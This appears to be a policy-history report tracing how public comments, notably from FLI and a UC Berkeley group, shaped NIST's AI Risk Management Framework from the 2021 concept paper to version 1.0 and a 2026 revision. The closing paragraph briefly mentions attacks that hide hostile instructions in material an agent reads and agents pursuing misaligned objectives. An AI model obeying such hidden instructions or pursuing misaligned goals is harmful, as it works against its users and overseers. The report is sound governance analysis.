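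NIST did not present the taxonomy as complete. The three groups were still in the first full draft of the framework in March 2022, but NIST had removed them by the second draft later that year. UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022) welcomed the end of a "confusing split" and approved of NIST's acknowledgement that all the qualities involve human judgement. Several of the university researchers who wrote it had also answered the original notice.

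### The October workshop

More than 800 people joined the online workshop on its first day. On its event page, NIST (2021) promised to share the feedback it had received and to take questions about its plans. Participants could also talk to NIST staff on Slack during breaks and after hours.

The agenda (NIST, 2021) listed nine panels over three days. The first day covered the need for the framework. One panel discussed which risks to individuals, organisations and societies NIST should address or "at a minimum, acknowledge", and another compared practice in different industries, such as finance and health care.

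The second day was about measuring trustworthiness, and NIST included "agreement on taxonomy of risks" in the day's theme. Agreement was an ambitious aim, because the draft had been public for only five days. The first two panels used the draft's terms. One covered technical characteristics, and the other covered both technical and socio-technical characteristics. Jen Gennai of Google moderated the third panel, on governance, and John Miller of ITI was a panellist. Their organisations had given NIST opposite advice on the subject. Readers of the summary analysis would have seen little sign of such disputes.

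The third day was about structure. NIST asked one panel whether and how to use risk management frameworks from outside AI. It asked a second panel the same question about existing AI resources, and also to consider organising the work around the AI life cycle. The first panel included David Palmer of the Federal Reserve Board. In its submission, the Chamber had recommended that NIST draw on SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's guidance to banks on managing the risks of their models. In a closing session, Tabassi and six of the moderators tried to synthesise the three days of discussion.

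Some commenters had a second chance to present their views, as panellists. Excluding NIST's opening session and the closing session, the agenda lists 30 panellists, 14 of them from companies or trade associations. Two panellists and a moderator came from Microsoft. Jack Clark represented Anthropic, an AI laboratory that had not sent a submission under its own name. The panels also included civil society groups, among them the National Fair Housing Alliance and the Center for Democracy and Technology. Nobody from FLI, the Berkeley group or Baum's institute was on a panel, so the commenters who had written most about catastrophic risk had to rely on their written submissions or speak from the audience.

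## What reached the concept paper of December 2021

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021) is an eight-page outline dated December 13, 2021. NIST (2021) released it the next day and took comments until January 25, 2022. NIST told reviewers that the paper "incorporates input" from the notice and the October workshop, but didn't identify which parts came from which commenter. Comparing the paper's wording with that of the notice and the submissions partly shows where its contents came from.

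### The outline

NIST named four audiences: people who design or develop AI systems, people who use or deploy them, people who evaluate or govern them, and people whom AI might harm or treat inequitably. The notice had not listed the fourth group as an audience. Its addition fits the requests of several commenters, including Johnson and DeepMind, who wanted affected groups to have a say. NIST did not firmly promise them a say, though. It wrote that all stakeholders should take part in managing risk, but listed "affected communities" among those who may count as stakeholders, depending on the application.

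The notice had left "risk" undefined. In the concept paper, NIST defined it as a composite of an event's probability and consequences. Baum had proposed multiplying the two, but the definition is standard in risk management and NIST gave no formula. NIST counted good consequences as well as bad ones, so an organisation assessing risk would also look for benefits.

The central part of the proposed framework is the Core, a set of outcomes under four functions. A hospital considering software to read X-rays might use them as follows:

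- **Map:** establish the context and list the risks. The hospital records which patients and staff the software is for, and what could go wrong.
- **Measure:** analyse, quantify or track those risks where possible. It tests how often the software misses a disease, and whether it misses more cases in some groups of patients.
- **Manage:** rank the risks by severity and respond to them. It might have a radiologist check every result, or decide against the software.
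- **Govern:** put policies, resources and responsibilities in place. It decides who will monitor errors after launch and who can withdraw the software.

The functions divide into categories and subcategories, as in the Cybersecurity Framework. NIST offered twelve sample categories and left the column for subcategories blank. Profiles would help an organisation choose the outcomes that matter most for a particular use or sector. Implementation Tiers would help it judge whether its processes and resources, including engineers with AI expertise, were enough.

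### Two passages that match submissions

In the overview, NIST gave an example of what makes AI risks unusually hard to manage. The passage closely follows the opening of the first comment from the Future of Life Institute (FLI).

| FLI's submission | Concept paper |
|---|---|
| "One of the greatest challenges" | "An example" of "unique challenges" |
| "long-term, low probability, systemic, and high impact" | The same words |
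| "catastrophic or even existential risks" | "costly outcomes or catastrophic risks" |
| "managing the aggregate risks" | The same words |
| "proactively ensure the alignment" | "ensure the alignment" |
| "advanced or general AI systems" | "advanced AI systems" |

The four descriptions of the effects come in the same order in both texts, and so do the two proposed responses, managing aggregate risks and aligning powerful systems, so coincidence is not a plausible explanation. NIST did not credit FLI, although it put a phrase from ISO 31000, the international standard on risk management, in quotation marks with a footnote.

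Most of the edits make the passage milder. NIST removed "existential", which refers to threats to humanity's survival, and added "costly outcomes" alongside catastrophe. It is less clear why NIST dropped "general". FLI left the word out when it restated the point under "Suggested Change", so NIST may have copied that version.

NIST also left out FLI's explanations of aggregate risks and alignment. FLI used "aggregate risks" for cases like its social media example, in which harm to a small share of users adds up, and "alignment" for making sure that a powerful system pursues the objectives its developers intended. The concept paper includes none of the practical requests FLI attached to the passage, including training on the pitfalls of misaligned systems, more NIST investment in safety research, and safety requirements for anyone seeking federal money for AI development. None of the twelve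 sample categories mentions aggregate risk or alignment. The closest match is a note under Manage about watching for risks that an organisation did not list at the start, which overlaps with FLI's request for monitoring after release.

The other clear match is with the Berkeley group's answer to topic 5, which recommended that a diverse, multidisciplinary team identify risks, "representing multiple departments of the organization" and including a similarly diverse set of outsiders. In a note on the Map function, NIST used the same six words and made the same points in the same order. The idea did not originate with the Berkeley group, which cited guidance from the Project Management Institute and Microsoft, but the phrasing suggests that NIST worked from the group's submission.

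NIST softened this request too. The team should be "sufficiently" diverse, but NIST didn't indicate what would suffice. It should also "ideally" include outsiders, so a company could follow the note with an entirely internal team.

### The attributes, old and new

NIST wrote that it had developed the framework's attributes "based on public feedback" from the notice and the workshop. This overstates the effect of the comments, since all eight attributes have predecessors in the original Federal Register list.

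| Concept paper | Number in the notice | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Consensus-driven and open | 1 | Stakeholders can "comment on" the work as well as contribute; NIST's remarks on its own track record are gone |
| 2. Clear | 3 | Adds government officials and NGO leaders as readers, and communication with customers and the public |
| 3. Common language | 2 | Adds metrics; no longer mentions defining "trust" and "trustworthiness" |
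| 4. Easily usable | 6 | "Readily usable" becomes "easily usable"; still about fitting into broader risk management |
| 5. Suitable for general and context-specific uses | 4 | No longer mentions organisations of all sizes or phases of the life cycle |
| 6. Risk-based, outcome-focused, cost-effective, voluntary and non-prescriptive | 5 | Adds "cost-effective"; drops the aims of innovation, education and research, and the reference to "intended use cases" |
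| 7. Consistent with other approaches | 7 | Adds showing where better resources are needed |
| 8. A living document | 8 | Drops the sentence on aspects of trustworthiness "not sufficiently developed" |

Some of these changes fit a commenter's request, but most have another possible explanation. "Cost-effective" is new to the list, but NIST had already used the term elsewhere in the notice. The addition of metrics fits the many comments on measurement, though NIST is a measurement agency and needed little persuading to include them.

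The Berkeley group had asked NIST to add usability as an attribute and suggested implementation guides to make the framework easier for different kinds of users. In the concept paper, the text under "Be easily usable" is mainly about adapting the framework to an organisation's existing risk management, as in the notice. It doesn't mention guides, though the heading looks like a direct reply to the group. Elsewhere in the paper, NIST promised to publish the framework in several formats, including interactive ones.

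The change to the eighth attribute is more suggestive. NIST had written that some aspects of trustworthiness might not be "sufficiently developed" for the first version. FLI endorsed the rest of the attribute but objected to this sentence, calling the phrase "highly subjective" and warning that NIST might postpone uncertain but serious risks. NIST deleted the sentence and kept the one FLI had endorsed, but it also cut explanatory sentences from other attributes and may have cut this one for brevity. The deletion removed an explicit reason for delay but did not commit NIST to covering any particular risk. NIST did not adopt FLI's proposed ninth attribute, on communicating new research and ways to manage uncertainty. Commenters also disagreed about what the first version could cover. The Berkeley group expected that guidance on some technical aspects of safety would take too long to be included.

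The concept paper also dropped the phrase "intended use cases", which the Berkeley group had pointed out was narrower than the rest of the notice. But NIST defined context under Map as including a system's "intended use", and the concept paper has no equivalent of the notice's reference to secondary uses and misuses, so on this subject it offered FLI and the Berkeley group less than the notice had.

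### Governance and the decision not to use AI

NIST had asked in topic 12 how far the framework should cover governance. The concept paper made Govern a separate function and had governance inform the other three. This was much closer to what Google, FLI and the Berkeley group wanted than to ITI's advice to leave the subject for later.

It is hard to credit the Govern function to a particular commenter, because NIST's Privacy Framework, which the notice named as a possible model, already had one. Of the governance examples in the notice's topic 12, the concept paper's sample categories under Govern include team diversity and regular monitoring but not grievance and redress.

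NIST addressed opposing concerns in one sample category under Manage. It called for a cost-benefit analysis that includes "the cost of not using AI", which fits Google's argument that rejecting an imperfect system can also do harm. The analysis could also include whether to develop or deploy the system "in the first place", which fits the Berkeley group's request that organisations consider avoiding unacceptable systems altogether.

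The main text of the concept paper lists avoidance as a possible response to risk, as the notice did. But the summary of Manage in the table of sample categories repeats the other four responses and omits "avoided". Although the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had objected to that word, NIST kept it in the main text, so the omission is more likely a drafting slip than a concession.

### What was already in the notice

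The structure carried over most clearly, with every part that NIST had described in topic 10, from functions to tiers, appearing in the concept paper. NIST acknowledged that the structure and its definitions were similar to those of the Cybersecurity and Privacy Frameworks. The new work was choosing the functions and adapting the parts to AI. For example, the notice described tiers as a measure of how fully an organisation had implemented a framework, while the concept paper links them to whether the organisation's resources are adequate. Dzombak and colleagues, Howard and the Chamber had shown interest in maturity models, which the tiers somewhat resemble, but NIST had mentioned tiers before receiving any of their comments.

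NIST used the phrase "catalog of outcomes" in the notice's fifth attribute. The software company BlackBerry repeated it in its submission, and NIST quoted BlackBerry in the summary analysis as support for the idea. The phrase then appeared in the concept paper. BlackBerry's comment shows that the company agreed with NIST, and it may have encouraged NIST to keep the phrase, but it is not evidence that NIST changed its approach. A reader who began with the summary analysis could easily conclude that NIST had taken the phrase from BlackBerry.

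### Requests that NIST left out

Neither *generality* nor *loyalty* is in the concept paper. The reference to "ever more powerful advanced AI systems" is about capability. NIST did not ask organisations to assess how many kinds of task a system can perform or to disclose whose interests it serves.

FLI and the Berkeley group had both asked for standard ways to report AI incidents, starting from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. FLI wanted NIST to maintain a confidential, anonymised version so that companies could report failures without damaging their reputations. The Berkeley group wanted voluntary templates, perhaps adapted from those that cybersecurity specialists use to disclose software flaws. The closest category in the concept paper covers documenting and reporting the risk management process and its outcomes, which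 an organisation could do without telling outsiders about any particular incident.

The paper contains no protection for whistleblowers and no equivalent of the internal ombudsman that FLI had suggested as an alternative. The closest wording to grievance and redress is "user feedback and override", which appears in a diagram caption as an example of a post-deployment activity. Override lets a bank employee reject the software's recommendation on a loan, but it doesn't give the applicant a way to challenge the refusal or obtain a remedy.

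Because the concept paper left all the subcategories blank, however, a missing measure could mean that NIST had rejected it or had not yet reached that level of detail. The later drafts are better evidence of which measures NIST rejected.

### The 2022 drafts and version 1.0

NIST published the first full draft of its *AI Risk Management Framework* on March 17, 2022, and described it in the accompanying bulletin as building on both the concept paper and the original notice. The second draft followed on August 18.

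NIST removed FLI's passage three months later, in the March draft, including the clause on aligning powerful systems. In its place, NIST wrote more generally that some risks are improbable in the short term while others may grow as systems evolve. In August, NIST restored FLI's four descriptions but paired each with its opposite, so that effects could also be short-term, highly probable, localised or low in impact. The list therefore no longer directed attention to rare disasters. In the concept paper it was an example of what makes AI risk distinctive, but in August NIST used it to describe what AI has in common with other technologies. The list remains in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) with that later meaning.

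NIST continued to address catastrophic risk after the concept paper. In the August draft, it wrote that where "catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation has sufficiently mitigated them. NIST kept this advice, slightly reworded, in version 1.0. The advice is more practical than anything on catastrophe in the concept paper. Its weakness is that it sets no threshold, so an organisation that follows the framework has to recognise the danger and decide for itself whether to stop.

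From March, NIST applied the note on diverse teams to the whole Core instead of only to Map, and asked for "diverse and multidisciplinary perspectives". It also weakened the note by dropping the part about several departments and making outsiders' views something an organisation might "potentially" include.

NIST also changed the structure. It dropped Implementation Tiers from the March draft, saying it might restore them if stakeholders found them helpful, but Part 2 of version 1.0 consists only of the Core and Profiles. In August, it moved Govern from last place to first. It had explained in the concept paper that it put Govern last to emphasise governance as a continual requirement. By August, the Core had 60 subcategories, which makes it easier to judge what NIST had done with the missing requests:

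- **Redress:** In March, NIST expanded "user feedback and override" to include appeal. This is closer to what the Berkeley group wanted, although an appeal doesn't guarantee a remedy.
- **Incidents:** The March draft included plans for incident response. In August, NIST added practices for identifying incidents and sharing information, but no reporting template.
- **Whistleblowers:** Neither draft has an outcome that protects employees who report risks. In March, NIST did ask for practices that ensure teams "actively challenge and question" steps in development.
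- **Generality and loyalty:** Neither is among the seven groups of trustworthy characteristics in version 1.0. The August draft does cover *knowledge limits*, which FLI had raised as a way to handle unexpected uses. FLI had taken that concept from NIST's own earlier work on explainable AI.

NIST also did more to meet the Berkeley group's request for implementation guides after the concept paper, announcing a companion Practice Guide in March and releasing a draft Playbook of suggested actions in August. It did not restore the sentence on aspects of trustworthiness "not sufficiently developed" to the list of attributes in either draft. In March it did add a related caveat, still in version 1.0, that a risk management framework may not yet be "readily applicable" where people have not settled how much risk is acceptable.

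### The framework in 2026

In version 1.0, NIST said it expected to formally review the framework, with input from the AI community, by 2028. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan directed the agency to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. As of August 2026, NIST reported that a revised version was in progress.

The directive affects several subjects that commenters had raised. The Berkeley group had listed disinformation and environmental damage as harms to society, and the August 2022 draft had a category on workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. It is less clear whether NIST will also remove the sentence on "diverse and multidisciplinary perspectives", since a mix of professional expertise would satisfy part of it.

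NIST has continued to use RFIs in its work on AI. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation published one on the security of AI agents, systems that can plan and act with limited human direction. It is much narrower than the 2021 notice, which covered every kind of AI and risks from bias to safety. The center asked about attacks, such as hostile instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, and about agents that pursue misaligned objectives without any attacker. None of the twelve topics in the 2021 notice covered the second problem, but FLI raised it in its submission.
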